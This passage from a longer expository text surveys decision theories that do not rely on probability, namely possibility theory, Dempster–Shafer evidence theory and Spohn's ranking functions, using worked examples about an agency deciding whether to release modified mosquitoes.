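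One explanation is that the 1 per cent chance of nothing attracts attention beside a certain million, so people avoid that risk. In the second pair, nothing is by far the most likely result of either ticket, so people compare the prizes instead. This explanation requires the chooser to change her frame of mind between the two decisions. The optimistic formula alone cannot produce the pattern, because the relative likelihood of $5 million is almost the same in both decisions (10/89 in the first and 10/90 in the second). She would need a κ low enough to prefer the certain million in the first decision and a higher κ to prefer the larger prize in the second.

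Guo makes the same claim for Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A pessimist who bets on black may focus on the possibility that no balls are black, while a bet on red has 30 winning balls whatever the mixture. If she bets on "red or yellow", she may focus on the possibility that none are yellow, which leaves 30 winning balls, while "black or yellow" always has 60. She therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as many people do.

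The theory is also meant to explain why people sometimes choose a plainly worse option. This makes the reversal after the supplier's price cut easier to accept, as long as the theory is read as a description of people's mistakes and not as advice.

Its flexibility makes it difficult to test. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a seasonal product with demand between 10 and 25 units and a peak at 15, for which the standard model gives an order of 19.18. Their retailer orders 15 if either φ or κ is below 0.56, and 25 if both are above 12.33. Otherwise, the order depends only on the smaller of the two, so an observer could not tell from the order whether the retailer lacked optimism or confidence.

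In a 2000 experiment, Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon found that people ordering stock tend to choose amounts between the average demand and the most profitable order. The focus theory fits this behaviour in the example if the smaller of φ and κ is between 0.76 and 1.2, but it gives no reason to expect a value in that range. Zhu and colleagues do offer one testable rule, that retailers should adopt the optimistic frame for products with high profit margins.

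## Possibility theory: the same structure with two linked measures

Guo's one-shot theory takes its degrees of possibility from possibility theory, which engineers and computer scientists developed from the late 1970s without building on Shackle. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two computer scientists in Toulouse, have done the most to develop it. In *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, they call Shackle its pioneer, and its basic rules are his with the scale reversed. But the theory goes further than he did on how degrees of possibility relate to probabilities and how they should change when someone learns something.

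### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution, π, gives each outcome on an exhaustive list a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (nothing stands in its way). As in Guo's theory, at least one outcome must get 1, but several can. The possibility of a hypothesis A is the possibility of the most possible outcome that would make A true:

Π(A) = the largest π(*s*) among the outcomes *s* that make A true

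It follows that Π(A or B) = max{Π(A), Π(B)}. The second measure is necessity, the degree to which A is certain. A hypothesis is certain to the extent that its opposite is impossible, so

N(A) = 1 − Π(not-A)

and N(A and B) = min{N(A), N(B)}.

If Shackle's maximum surprise is 1, then Π(A) = 1 − y(A), and N(A) = y(not-A), which is his degree of belief in A. The possibilities in the release example are therefore 1 for W (works), 0.8 for F (fades out), 0.3 for H (harms other species) and 0.6 for R (something unlisted), as under Guo's theory. The necessity of W is 1 minus the largest of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.2. The necessity of not-H is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These are the same degrees of belief that the scientists had under Shackle's theory.

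The scientists could also start from what they are willing to assert and derive the possibilities from that. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) explains how. If a scientist is certain of A to degree α, the outcomes that fit A keep a possibility of 1. The others get 1 − α, the highest value her certainty allows, because she should not rule out more than her information justifies. If she makes several assertions, each outcome gets the lowest of the values they give it.

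Suppose the scientists are certain to degree 0.7 that the release won't harm other species, to degree 0.4 that it will either work or fade out, and to degree 0.2 that it will work. H conflicts with all three assertions, so it gets the lowest of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. R conflicts with the second and third and gets 0.6, and F conflicts only with the third and gets 0.8. This gives the original distribution without anyone having to imagine being surprised, but the scientists still need to know what "certain to degree 0.7" means.

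### Fuzzy sets and Spohn's objection

In *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978), Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, started from the meaning of vague words. He had earlier invented fuzzy sets, to which things can belong to a degree. In his definition of "young", a person belongs to the set of young people completely at 20, to degree about 0.7 at 28, to degree 0.5 at 30 and not at all at 40. Zadeh proposed that if all we know about John is that he is young, the possibility that he is 28 is also about 0.7.

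His other well-known example is the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. Zadeh measures possibility here by how easily Hans could eat them. Hans can easily eat up to four, so each of those numbers has a possibility of 1, while eight has a possibility of 0.2. But he nearly always eats two, so the probability of three is only 0.1. Zadeh concluded that a high possibility doesn't imply a high probability, although anything impossible must also be improbable.

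The two examples use "possible" in different senses. John's possible ages are the ages he might be, for all we know, while Hans's possible breakfasts are those he is able to eat. Shackle was concerned only with the first. In a 2011 survey for Mathware & Soft Computing Magazine, Dubois and Prade observe that Zadeh's paper leans towards the second. Their own work mostly uses the first.

Spohn objects that the whole approach confuses vagueness with uncertainty. People may be unsure whether Konstanz is a town or a city because the words "town" and "city" are vague. More information about Konstanz would not help them, though it would help someone who is uncertain about the effects of a mosquito release to learn more about those effects.

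Spohn is right about Konstanz, but John's age is different. John has an exact age, which we could look up, and the vague word "young" is only our evidence about it, so Zadeh's step from the word to the possible ages is reasonable. However, not all the rules for vague words apply to uncertainty. Huber explains in *Belief and Degrees of Belief* that the degree to which Sophia is both young and black-haired is the smaller of the two separate degrees. If the same rule held for uncertainty, "F and R" would have a possibility of 0.6, although the two outcomes exclude each other.

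Possibility can also be defined without fuzzy sets. Huber's definition has only three conditions: a contradiction has a possibility of 0, the full set of outcomes has a possibility of 1, and "A or B" has the larger of the possibilities of A and B. Spohn accepts that Dubois and Prade use "possibility" as a neutral name for anything with this structure. He thinks this neutrality has a drawback, because someone who doesn't know what the numbers mean can't know how to measure or revise them. Possibility theorists have two main interpretations of the numbers, one in which they only put outcomes in order and another in which they set limits on probabilities.

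### Possibility as an order

On the ordinal reading, the scientists could replace 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 with "fully possible", "quite possible", "less possible" and "barely possible". The rules for "and", "or" and "not" need only a ranking and a way to reverse it. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis used this kind of ranking to explain statements about what would have happened, ordering possible worlds by their similarity to ours.

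A simple logic of uncertain statements needs only an ordering of degrees of certainty. Suppose the scientists are certain to degree 0.7 that the change will spread, and to degree 0.4 that if it spreads, the disease will decline. They must then be certain to at least degree 0.4 that the disease will decline. A conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise, an idea that Dubois and Prade trace to Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus.

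An order also helps with rules that have exceptions. Suppose, considering only these two outcomes, that releases generally work but those in cold regions generally fade out. In possibility theory, "if A, then generally B" means that "A and B" is more possible than "A and not-B". If the agency ranks every combination as high as the two rules allow, success in a warm region comes first, fading out in either kind of region comes second, and success in a cold region comes last. The agency can therefore keep both rules, expecting a release to work until it learns that the region is cold and then expecting the change to fade out.

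This reading suits Shackle's purpose best because it does not use probabilities. But, like his theory, it cannot accommodate frequencies from contained trials, and an order alone provides no way to weigh possibility against utility.

### Possibility as a limit on probability

On the numerical reading, possibility is an upper limit on probability and necessity is a lower limit. If harm has a possibility of 0.3, its probability is at most 0.3. The probability distributions that respect all the limits form the *credal set*. It contains every distribution P for which

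N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

whatever the hypothesis A.

The agency's original probabilities (0.60 for W, 0.30 for F, and 0.05 each for H and R) belong to the credal set for its possibilities. Three comparisons are enough to check this.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| H or R | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| F, H or R | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Any other hypothesis that excludes W has the same upper limit as one of these three and is no more probable than that one. A hypothesis that includes W has an upper limit of 1, which no probability can exceed. The lower limits then also hold, because each is 1 minus the upper limit for the opposite hypothesis.

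The credal set is large enough to include both a distribution that gives W a probability of 1 and one that gives W and F 0.2 each and H and R 0.3 each. With the utilities from the original example, releasing has an expected utility of 1 under the first and 0.30 under the second. Holding off has an expected utility of 0.45, so the limits alone do not determine which option is better.

Complete ignorance is easy to represent in this way. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, point out that if every outcome has a possibility of 1, the credal set contains every probability distribution. The one with equal probabilities has no special status. (Upper limits of this kind also meet a standard test of coherence for bets, and statisticians can construct them from data.)

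Exact knowledge is harder to represent. The rule for "or" means that a hypothesis, its opposite or both must have a possibility of 1, so every hypothesis has a lower limit of 0 or an upper limit of 1. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times therefore can't use a possibility measure to say that the probability of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51.

Shackle would probably have rejected the numerical reading for crucial decisions, because he didn't think such decisions had probabilities that the limits could enclose. Yet it preserves one advantage of his theory. Adding X, in which the disease adapts, lowered the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.04, but if the scientists instead add X with a possibility of 0.9, the upper limit for harm stays at 0.3. The lower limits do fall, from 0.2 to 0.1 for W and from 0.4 to 0.1 for "W or F", because W and F would both be false if X were true.

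### Converting probabilities into possibilities

Someone with exact probabilities may want to convert them into possibilities, perhaps to combine laboratory frequencies with a colleague's rough opinion. One method is to divide every probability by the highest one, so that the most probable outcome gets 1, but Dubois and Prade show that this can produce upper limits that are too low. In the release example, "H or R" has a probability of 0.10 but would get a possibility of only 0.08.

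They recommend a different conversion, in which an outcome's possibility is the total probability of all outcomes no more probable than it. F gets 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, and H and R each get 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

| Outcome | Probability | Divided by the highest | Recommended conversion | Agency's own possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F: fades out | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
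| H: harms other species | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| R: something unlisted | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

The recommended possibilities are the lowest that keep the outcomes in order of probability, give equally probable outcomes the same possibility and allow the original probabilities. They are lower than the agency's because they come from exact probabilities, which contain more information than the agency's judgements of surprise.

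The conversion loses some of that information. The probability of harm was exactly 0.05, but a possibility of 0.10 allows it to be anything from 0 to 0.10. Only a reader who knows which formula produced the possibilities can recover the original probabilities. A scientist with reliable frequencies therefore has no reason to convert them unless she needs to combine them with something less exact.

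### Learning that the change does not work

Suppose the agency releases the mosquitoes and learns that the change isn't working as intended, but doesn't yet know why. W is now impossible. F, H and R have possibilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, but one of these outcomes has happened, so the agency must raise at least one of the values to 1.

Probabilists use the rule that the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B if A is true. Possibility theorists copy it in two ways:

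Π(A and B) = min{Π(A), Π(B if A)}

or

Π(A and B) = Π(A) × Π(B if A)

The first is Shackle's own rule for "and", restated for possibility instead of surprise. A is "not W", which had a possibility of 0.8. For H, the minimum of 0.8 and the new possibility must be 0.3, so the new possibility is 0.3. R likewise stays at 0.6. For F, the minimum must be 0.8, so any number from 0.8 to 1 works. Dubois and Prade choose 1, the highest, on the principle that nobody should rule out more than the information does. Under the product rule, the agency divides each of the three possibilities by 0.8.

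| Outcome | Before | Minimum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F: fades out | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| H: harms other species | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| R: something unlisted | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Under both rules the agency now believes the change has faded out, to degree 0.4 with the minimum rule and 0.25 with the product rule. The minimum rule needs only an ordering of the outcomes, so it suits the ordinal reading. The product rule keeps the ratios between the remaining outcomes, which are meaningful only on a numerical scale.

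The product rule also answers Arrow's objection that Shackle's theory gives no reason to divide money between independent ventures. If each of two ventures has a 0.5 possibility of failing, the possibility that both fail is 0.25 under the product rule, compared with 0.5 under Shackle's rule.

The numerical reading, though, allows a third way to learn. The agency could update every probability distribution in the credal set by the ordinary rule for probabilities and find the limits on the results. In this case there are none. For example, the credal set contains a distribution with 0.7 for W and 0.3 for H, which gives H a probability of 1 once W is ruled out. Other distributions in the set do the same for F and R. All three outcomes therefore end up with a possibility of 1, as if the agency had never known anything about them. The same thing happens whenever the agency learns something that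 it did not believe to any degree beforehand.

Updating each distribution can therefore give the agency a probability of harm above the product rule's 0.375. Dubois and Prade think the product rule is for news that changes someone's general picture, while updating each distribution is for applying an unchanged general picture to a particular case. A doctor can easily make this distinction because she has statistics about many patients and a test result from one. It is less clear how the agency could make it, since its general picture is of this one release.

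Spohn is therefore partly right to complain that possibility theory has several formal rules for conditioning and little guidance on which to use. The ordinal reading does settle the choice, because it has no ratios to preserve, but someone who adopts the numerical reading has to choose between two methods that can disagree completely. Aambø (2026), in *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, derives both Bayesian updating and a form of possibilistic conditioning from one general definition. This shows that the two share a mathematical form, but it doesn't help the agency decide which reading to adopt.

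All of these methods treat the news as certain. In *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, Dubois and Prade (2013) also consider uncertain news and compare their rule for it with Spohn's.

### Nested evidence and conflicting evidence

Possibility measures are a special case within Dempster–Shafer theory, which the American statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, a person divides a total weight of 1 among *sets* of outcomes. Weight on a set represents evidence that the true outcome is in the set, without favouring any member. Her belief in a proposition A is the total weight on sets whose members would all make A true. The plausibility of A is the total weight on sets with at least one member that would make A true.

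Huber gives the example of Sophia, who knows almost nothing about wine and wonders whether an Austrian wine called Schilcher is red or white. She puts all the weight on the set "red or white", so her degree of belief in each colour is 0. If she knows that a coin is fair, she puts a weight of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails. With exact probabilities, she might give 0.5 to each answer in both cases.

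The theory reduces to possibility theory when the sets are nested, so that each contains the one before. Plausibility is then the same as possibility, and belief is the same as necessity. The agency's possibilities correspond to these weights:

| Set of outcomes | Weight |
|---|---|
| W | 0.2 |
| W, F | 0.2 |
| W, F, R | 0.3 |
| W, F, R, H | 0.3 |

R is in the last two sets, so its possibility is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The weights also explain the product rule. When the agency learns that W is false, it crosses W out of every set. The first set is now empty, so the agency discards its weight and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.8.

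The agency can also use the weights to turn its possibilities into probabilities, by dividing the weight on each set equally among its members. W gets 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.475, and F, R and H get 0.275, 0.175 and 0.075. This adds information the agency did not have, and it brings back the problem with equal probabilities. If the scientists split H into harm to fish and harm to birds, each with a possibility of 0.3, the last set has five members and the probability of harm rises to 0.12.

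Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets used this calculation in reverse. They reasoned that a person who has to bet must name exact probabilities even if her evidence doesn't support them, and that she may have reached them by dividing weights equally. They looked for the least informative state of knowledge that would lead to the same bets, and proved that it is always a possibility distribution. For the agency's original probabilities, this distribution gives W, F, H and R possibilities of 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. These are more cautious than the 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 from the earlier conversion, which Dubois and Prade intend for observed frequencies.

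Shafer described nested evidence as "pointing in a single direction", but much evidence does not do this. According to course notes from NC State (2022), Shafer criticized Shackle as too optimistic in banning the appearance of conflict.

Suppose the agency receives two independent reports of equal quality, one supporting W and the other supporting H, each to degree 0.5. In Dempster–Shafer theory, each report puts a weight of 0.5 on its favoured outcome and 0.5 on the full list. To combine the reports, the agency multiplies the weights for each pair of sets and assigns the product to the outcomes that the two sets share. W and H have no outcome in common, so the agency discards the 0.25 for that pair and rescales the rest. This leaves a weight of one third each on W, H and the full list. The agency now has some belief in both W and H, and none in F or R.

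In possibility theory, the first report gives W a possibility of 1 and every other outcome 0.5, and the second does the same for H. If the agency takes the lower value for each outcome, all four get 0.5. The gap between 0.5 and 1 measures how far the reports contradict each other. If the agency then divides by 0.5 to bring the maximum back to 1, every outcome becomes fully possible, and the agency loses even the evidence that both reports gave against F and R.

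One merit of the minimum is that hearing the same report twice has no more effect than hearing it once. Aambø proves that, under some natural conditions, no other rule for combining degrees has this property. But the agency then can't treat agreement between two independent reports as stronger evidence than either report alone.

A different rule for combining reports could preserve part of the evidence. The agency could give W and H a possibility of 1 and F and R a possibility of one third, and so believe to degree two thirds that either W or H will happen. It still couldn't record any support for W or for H separately, because nested sets never support two rival outcomes at once. A single report that ruled out F and R to degree two thirds, without distinguishing W from H, would lead to the same degrees for W and H. Yet the agency should respond differently in the two situations, because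 it can make progress by finding out which report is wrong only when the reports conflict.

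## Ranking functions: degrees of disbelief with a rule for learning

Possibility theory has several rules for learning and no agreed way to choose between them. Spohn began with the problem of learning. By the 1980s, philosophers had good theories of how a person should revise her beliefs when she learns that she was wrong, but these theories covered only a single revision. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), Spohn introduced ranking functions to describe any number of revisions in a row. They share Shackle's rules for "or" and "not", but their different rule for "and" gives them a complete account of how degrees of disbelief change, which Shackle's theory lacks.

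### Changing one's mind more than once

AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person by the set of propositions she believes, ordered by how reluctant she would be to give up each one. When she learns something that contradicts her beliefs, she gives up the ones she holds least firmly first, until the rest are consistent with what she learned.

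Huber, in *Ranking Theory*, gives an example where this stops working. On Monday, Sophia believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always right. She then hears a forecast of rain for both days. She holds her belief about Wednesday least firmly, so she gives it up. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always right, and she needs an ordering to choose between these explanations. She no longer has one, because the AGM rule used her old ordering to produce new beliefs but did not produce a new ordering. In *Ranks AGM Style*, Spohn wrote that belief revision theory "does not deserve its name" until it solves this problem.

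Spohn considered two ways to repair this by revising the ordering as well, and rejected both. Suppose the mosquito agency orders its outcomes, from least to most disbelieved, as W (the change works), F (it fades out), R (something unlisted happens) and H (it harms other species), and then learns that the change does not work. One rule moves every outcome that fits the news ahead of every outcome that doesn't, which gives F, R, H, W. The agency would then find success harder to believe than harm to other species, which is reasonable only if the news is beyond doubt. The other rule moves only the least disbelieved outcome that fits the news to the front, which gives F, W, R, H. This gives the news too little weight, because if the agency later learned that the change had not faded out, it would go back to believing that the change works.

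The agency also couldn't undo a revision if the news turned out to be wrong. Under the rule that produces F, R, H, W, the result would have been the same if W had started in second or third place, so nobody can recover the old ordering from the new one. Other researchers nevertheless developed rules of both kinds in the 1990s. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed extra postulates for repeated revision, which allow either kind.

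Spohn concluded from these failures that a person who revises her beliefs must specify how firmly she accepts the new information. He also concluded that her ordering of outcomes must record how far apart they are, so some places in it may be empty.

### Ranks and conditional ranks

A ranking function, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), gives each proposition a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity, as its degree of disbelief. A contradiction has infinite rank, at least one outcome on an exhaustive list has rank 0, and

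κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

A person disbelieves A if its rank is above 0. She believes A if she disbelieves not-A, and she suspends judgement if A and not-A both have rank 0. Suppose the agency's scientists give ranks of 0 to W, 1 to F, 4 to H and 2 to R. They believe W with firmness 1, because "not W" has the same rank as F, its least disbelieved possibility. They believe with firmness 2 that the change will either work or fade out, and with firmness 4 that it will not harm other species.

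So far this is Shackle's theory with different numbers. The new step is a definition of the rank of B on the supposition that A is true:

κ(B if A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

Rearranging it gives the rule for "and":

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B if A)

In ranking theory, the two obstacles to a joint hypothesis add up, whereas in Shackle's theory only the larger one counts. According to Spohn, Shackle gave little explanation for rejecting a rule like this, beyond saying that his own was simpler and less unrealistic.

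Addition has the advantage that subtraction can undo it. If A has rank 2 and "A and B" has rank 5, the rank of B given A must be 3. A maximum cannot be undone this way, which is why the minimum rule of possibility theory left a range of values for F. So someone who has ranked all the outcomes has also settled how she would respond to any news she does not consider impossible.

Suppose the agency learns that the change does not work. "Not W" had rank 1, so the agency subtracts 1 from the ranks of F, H and R. The last column of the table shows what happens if the news is less than certain.

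| Outcome | Rank before | After learning "not W" for certain | After accepting "not W" with firmness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 0 | ∞ | 2 |
| F: fades out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H: harms other species | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| R: something unlisted | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agency now believes with firmness 1 that the change has faded out, and its disbelief in harm has weakened from 4 to 3. The distances between F, H and R have not changed.

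This is the product rule of possibility theory on another scale. If each step in rank halves the possibility, W, F, H and R start at 1, 0.5, 0.0625 and 0.25. Dividing the last three by 0.5 gives 1, 0.125 and 0.5, which correspond to ranks of 0, 3 and 1. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, call the two theories equivalent in form. In their view, the theories differ in how the degrees are interpreted, which possibility theorists left open. If giving something a rank above 0 means taking it to be false, the rules for ranks amount to requiring that beliefs be consistent, including beliefs held on a supposition.

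Addition also lets small surprises accumulate. Under Shackle's rules, a doctor could see ten positive tests in a row without weakening her disbelief in an illness. Suppose instead that she uses a ranking function, which gives the illness rank 3 and a false alarm in a healthy patient rank 1. If the tests are independent, three false alarms together have rank 3. She therefore suspends judgement after three positive results and believes that the patient is ill after a fourth.

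But this works only if she disbelieves in each false alarm, and in the original example 40 per cent of healthy patients tested positive. If she gives a false alarm rank 1, she must believe that none of any ten healthy patients will test positive, although the probability of that is below 1 per cent.

The threshold for belief can be set higher than rank 0. People who say they believe that a politician will be re-elected may hesitate when asked if they *really* believe it, and Spohn allows for this by letting the required firmness vary. Wherever a person sets the threshold, her beliefs at any one time are consistent and include everything that follows from them.

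A higher requirement does affect learning, as Raidl and Rott found in *Threshold-based belief change*. In AGM theory, a person who learns something compatible with her beliefs keeps them all. This principle, called Preservation, fails once belief requires more than minimal firmness. Suppose the agency counts only a firmness above 1 as belief. It then believes that nothing unlisted will happen, but has no belief about whether the change will work. When it learns that the change does not work, the rank of R falls from 2 to 1, and it no longer believes that nothing unlisted will happen.

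### Learning from doubtful news

An agency that learns "not W" for certain gives W infinite rank, and no later evidence can bring it down again. If the monitoring equipment turns out to have been faulty, the agency is stuck. Spohn therefore lets the person attach a firmness, *x*, to what she learns. In *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007), Spohn writes the rule for learning A with firmness *x* as

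κ′(B) = min{κ(B if A), κ(B if not-A) + *x*}

where κ′ is the new rank. The person keeps the distances between the outcomes in which A is true, and also the distances between those in which it is false. She then shifts the two groups until A has rank 0 and not-A has rank *x*.

With a firmness of 2, "not W" gives the ranks in the last column of the table. If the agency then discovers the fault in its equipment, it can apply the rule again, this time accepting W with its old firmness of 1. That restores the original ranks of 0, 1, 4 and 2 exactly. (Huber has also proved, under certain assumptions, that a person must follow rules of this kind if her beliefs are to stay consistent through every series of revisions.)

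The rule also solves Sophia's problem. In Huber's version, after hearing the forecast she disbelieves to degree 13 that she misheard it, and to degree 7 that Tuesday will be sunny. Every possibility in which she misheard has a rank of at least 13, so the least disbelieved possibility in which Tuesday is sunny, at rank 7, must be one in which she heard correctly. When Tuesday turns out sunny, she concludes that forecasts are not always right and goes back to expecting a sunny Wednesday.

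The rule does not determine how firmly to accept the news. Spohn thinks rationality constrains only how someone adjusts her other beliefs to an experience, not how strongly the experience first affects her. The agency may find it easier to judge the strength of a report than how firmly it should believe the news afterwards. In 1991, Prakash Shenoy proposed a version of the rule that uses the strength of the report. A report of strength 2 against W adds 2 to W's rank, and the agency then subtracts the same amount from every rank so that the lowest is 0 again. Starting from the original ranks, W has rank 1 after one such report and rank 3 after a second, independent one. Because the strengths add, the order of the reports doesn't matter.

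This method also preserves evidence the agency lost when it combined conflicting reports by taking the lower possibility. If every outcome starts at rank 0 and the agency receives two reports of strength 1, one for W and one for H, then W and H end up at rank 0 and F and R at rank 1.

None of these rules applies when somebody thinks of a new outcome, because it has no rank to shift. Huber's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (2009) recommends giving any new possibility rank 0. Suppose the agency did this with X, in which the disease adapts to the modified mosquitoes. Its other ranks would stay the same, but it would no longer believe that the change will work, just as if the residual hypothesis had zero surprise. This is cautious, and the agency can raise the rank of X as soon as it has evidence against it. Until then, anyone who describes a new possibility, however far-fetched,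 can make the agency suspend judgement on most of what it expected.

### Measuring ranks

Adding and subtracting ranks requires the distances between them to mean something. To measure these distances, Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, replaced Shackle's noticeable differences in surprise with the pattern of what a person still believes after giving up certain other beliefs.

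Giving up a belief in this sense means suspending judgement about it. The person lowers the ranks of the outcomes in which the belief is false, all by the same amount, until the lowest of them is 0. Suppose an experimenter asks the agency to give up its belief that neither F nor R will happen. F's rank falls from 1 to 0 and R's from 2 to 1. The agency no longer disbelieves F but still disbelieves R, so the experimenter can infer that R had the higher rank.

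A single request of this kind reveals only the order of two outcomes, but a series of requests also reveals the distances between ranks. To compare the gap between R and H with the gap between W and F, the experimenter starts again from the original ranks and asks the agency to give up its belief that neither R nor H will happen. R falls from 2 to 0 and H from 4 to 2. He then asks it to give up its belief that neither F nor H will happen. Because F has rank 1 and H now has rank 2, the agency becomes open to F but still disbelieves H. If H had started at 3, it would then have had the same rank as F, and the agency would have become open to both. The experimenter can therefore distinguish the two sets of ranks even though they put the outcomes in the same order.

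Hild and Spohn proved that, with enough propositions to compare, such answers determine every rank once someone has chosen a unit. Doubling all the agency's ranks would leave the answers the same, but replacing the 4 with a 3 would change them. Spohn compares this to the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who made numerical utilities acceptable to economists in 1944 by deriving them from preferences. This way of measuring ranks is a good answer to the complaint that Shackle's numbers only put outcomes in order, and it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to bet.

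The proof assumes that the person's answers follow certain laws. For example, the order in which she gives up her disbelief in two mutually exclusive propositions must not matter. Real people may have no settled idea of what they would believe after giving up several beliefs in succession, so the result is more useful for explaining what ranks mean than for finding them.

The unit is also specific to one person, so two biologists' ranks are still not directly comparable. Kern-Isberner and colleagues liken this to the problem of comparing utilities between people. Huber proposes defining the unit by counting informants. To measure how strongly a woman disbelieves that Madrid is the capital of Spain, an experimenter could put her in a busy square there and count how many passers-by have to tell her that it is before she stops disbelieving it. The method requires her to regard the passers-by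 as independent of one another and only minimally reliable. Such informants are rare, and Huber treats them as a theoretical construct.

### Ranks as very small probabilities

The rules for ranks look like the rules for probabilities with each operation replaced by a simpler one.

| | Probabilities | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive list | Numbers sum to 1 | Lowest number is 0 |
| "A or B", if exclusive | Add | Take the smaller |
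| "A and B" | Multiply P(A) by P(B if A) | Add κ(A) and κ(B if A) |
| "B if A" | Divide P(A and B) by P(A) | Subtract κ(A) from κ(A and B) |

Ranks resemble probabilities because they behave like orders of magnitude of small probabilities. If each step in rank multiplies the probability by 0.01, rank 1 stands for a probability of about 0.01 and rank 2 for about 0.0001. The probability that at least one of two events with these ranks happens is then about 0.0101, which is close enough to 0.01 to count as rank 1. If the events are independent, the probability that both happen is about 0.000001, which is rank 3. Most theorems about probability, including those about independence, have a counterpart for ranks.

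The correspondence is exact only if the factor is *infinitesimal*, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. With a factor of 0.01, a hundred exclusive outcomes of rank 1 would have a total probability of 1, although the rule for "or" would still give "one of them occurs" rank 1. With an infinitesimal factor, no finite number of such outcomes could add up to a higher order of magnitude. Spohn also saw no ranking counterpart to the mathematics of averaging, so a theory of choice based on ranks has to combine ranks with utilities in some other way.

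### The lottery paradox

The lottery paradox is the main obstacle to defining belief as very high probability. Suppose a person believes whatever she gives a probability of at least 0.99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so she believes of every ticket that it will lose. If she also believes whatever follows from her beliefs, she believes that no ticket will win, though she knows that one will. Raising the threshold to a higher value below 1 doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises in a larger lottery. A threshold of exactly 1 would avoid it, but she would then believe only what she was certain of.

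One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that a person must believe everything that follows from her beliefs taken together. This is not unreasonable, since the author of a long book may believe every sentence in it and still expect it to contain a mistake. Spohn rejects this solution because it gives up what he considers a basic requirement of rational belief. With ranks, as with degrees of surprise, a person instead avoids the contradiction by suspending judgement about every ticket.

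Infinitesimal probabilities don't make the reduction work either. Spohn would bet his life on something whose probability was only infinitesimally less than 1, but he would not bet it on most of his beliefs. Hannes Leitgeb has tried to connect belief with probability while keeping the requirement about consequences. But in his theory, what a person believes can depend on how she divides up the possibilities, which Spohn finds intolerable.

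Spohn recommends keeping both ranking theory and probability theory, and developing them independently until someone gives a convincing account of how they are related. He calls this "methodological separatism". One can combine them formally by giving each outcome both a rank and a probability, but Spohn is not sure that such combinations have more than a formal meaning.

His advice is sensible for philosophers, who can wait for an answer, but less helpful for the agency. Its scientists gave F a probability of 0.30 and also disbelieve F to degree 1. Under separatism these judgements do not contradict each other, but the agency has to decide whether to prepare for the change fading out, and it has no rule for choosing which judgement to use.

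### Many unlikely ways to cause harm

The largest loss in moving from probabilities to ranks comes from the rule for "or". Suppose the agency identifies a way the release could harm other species, but only if three independent safeguards fail. It gives each failure a rank of 1, so this route to harm has rank 3. The scientists then identify 999 more such routes, each with its own three safeguards. The rank of harm by at least one of the 1,000 routes is still 3, because the rule takes the smallest rank among the alternatives. If each safeguard had a 0.1 probability of failing, each route would have a probability of 0.001, but the probability of harm by at least one of them would be 0.63.

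Spohn compares probability to a fight over territory, in which a team holds as much as all its members hold together, and ranks to a race, in which a team is only as good as its best member. He adds that the slower members still matter because they determine how far the team falls if the leader drops back. If the agency closed one of the 1,000 routes, the rank of harm would stay at 3 because the others would remain open, but if there were only one route, closing it would remove the danger. Ranks can therefore represent how much protection each safeguard adds and what remains when a route is closed, but not how the danger grows with the number of routes.

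## Decision rules for possibilities and ranks

To decide about the release, the mosquito agency has to combine degrees of possibility or ranks with utilities. Expected utility does this by multiplying and adding, which makes no sense for degrees that only order outcomes. In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, Dubois and Prade (1995) proposed rules that use only minimums, maximums and a way to reverse the scale.

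### The pessimistic and optimistic rules

Under the cautious rule, the pessimistic value of an option is the smallest of the numbers

max{1 − π(*s*), *u*(*s*)}

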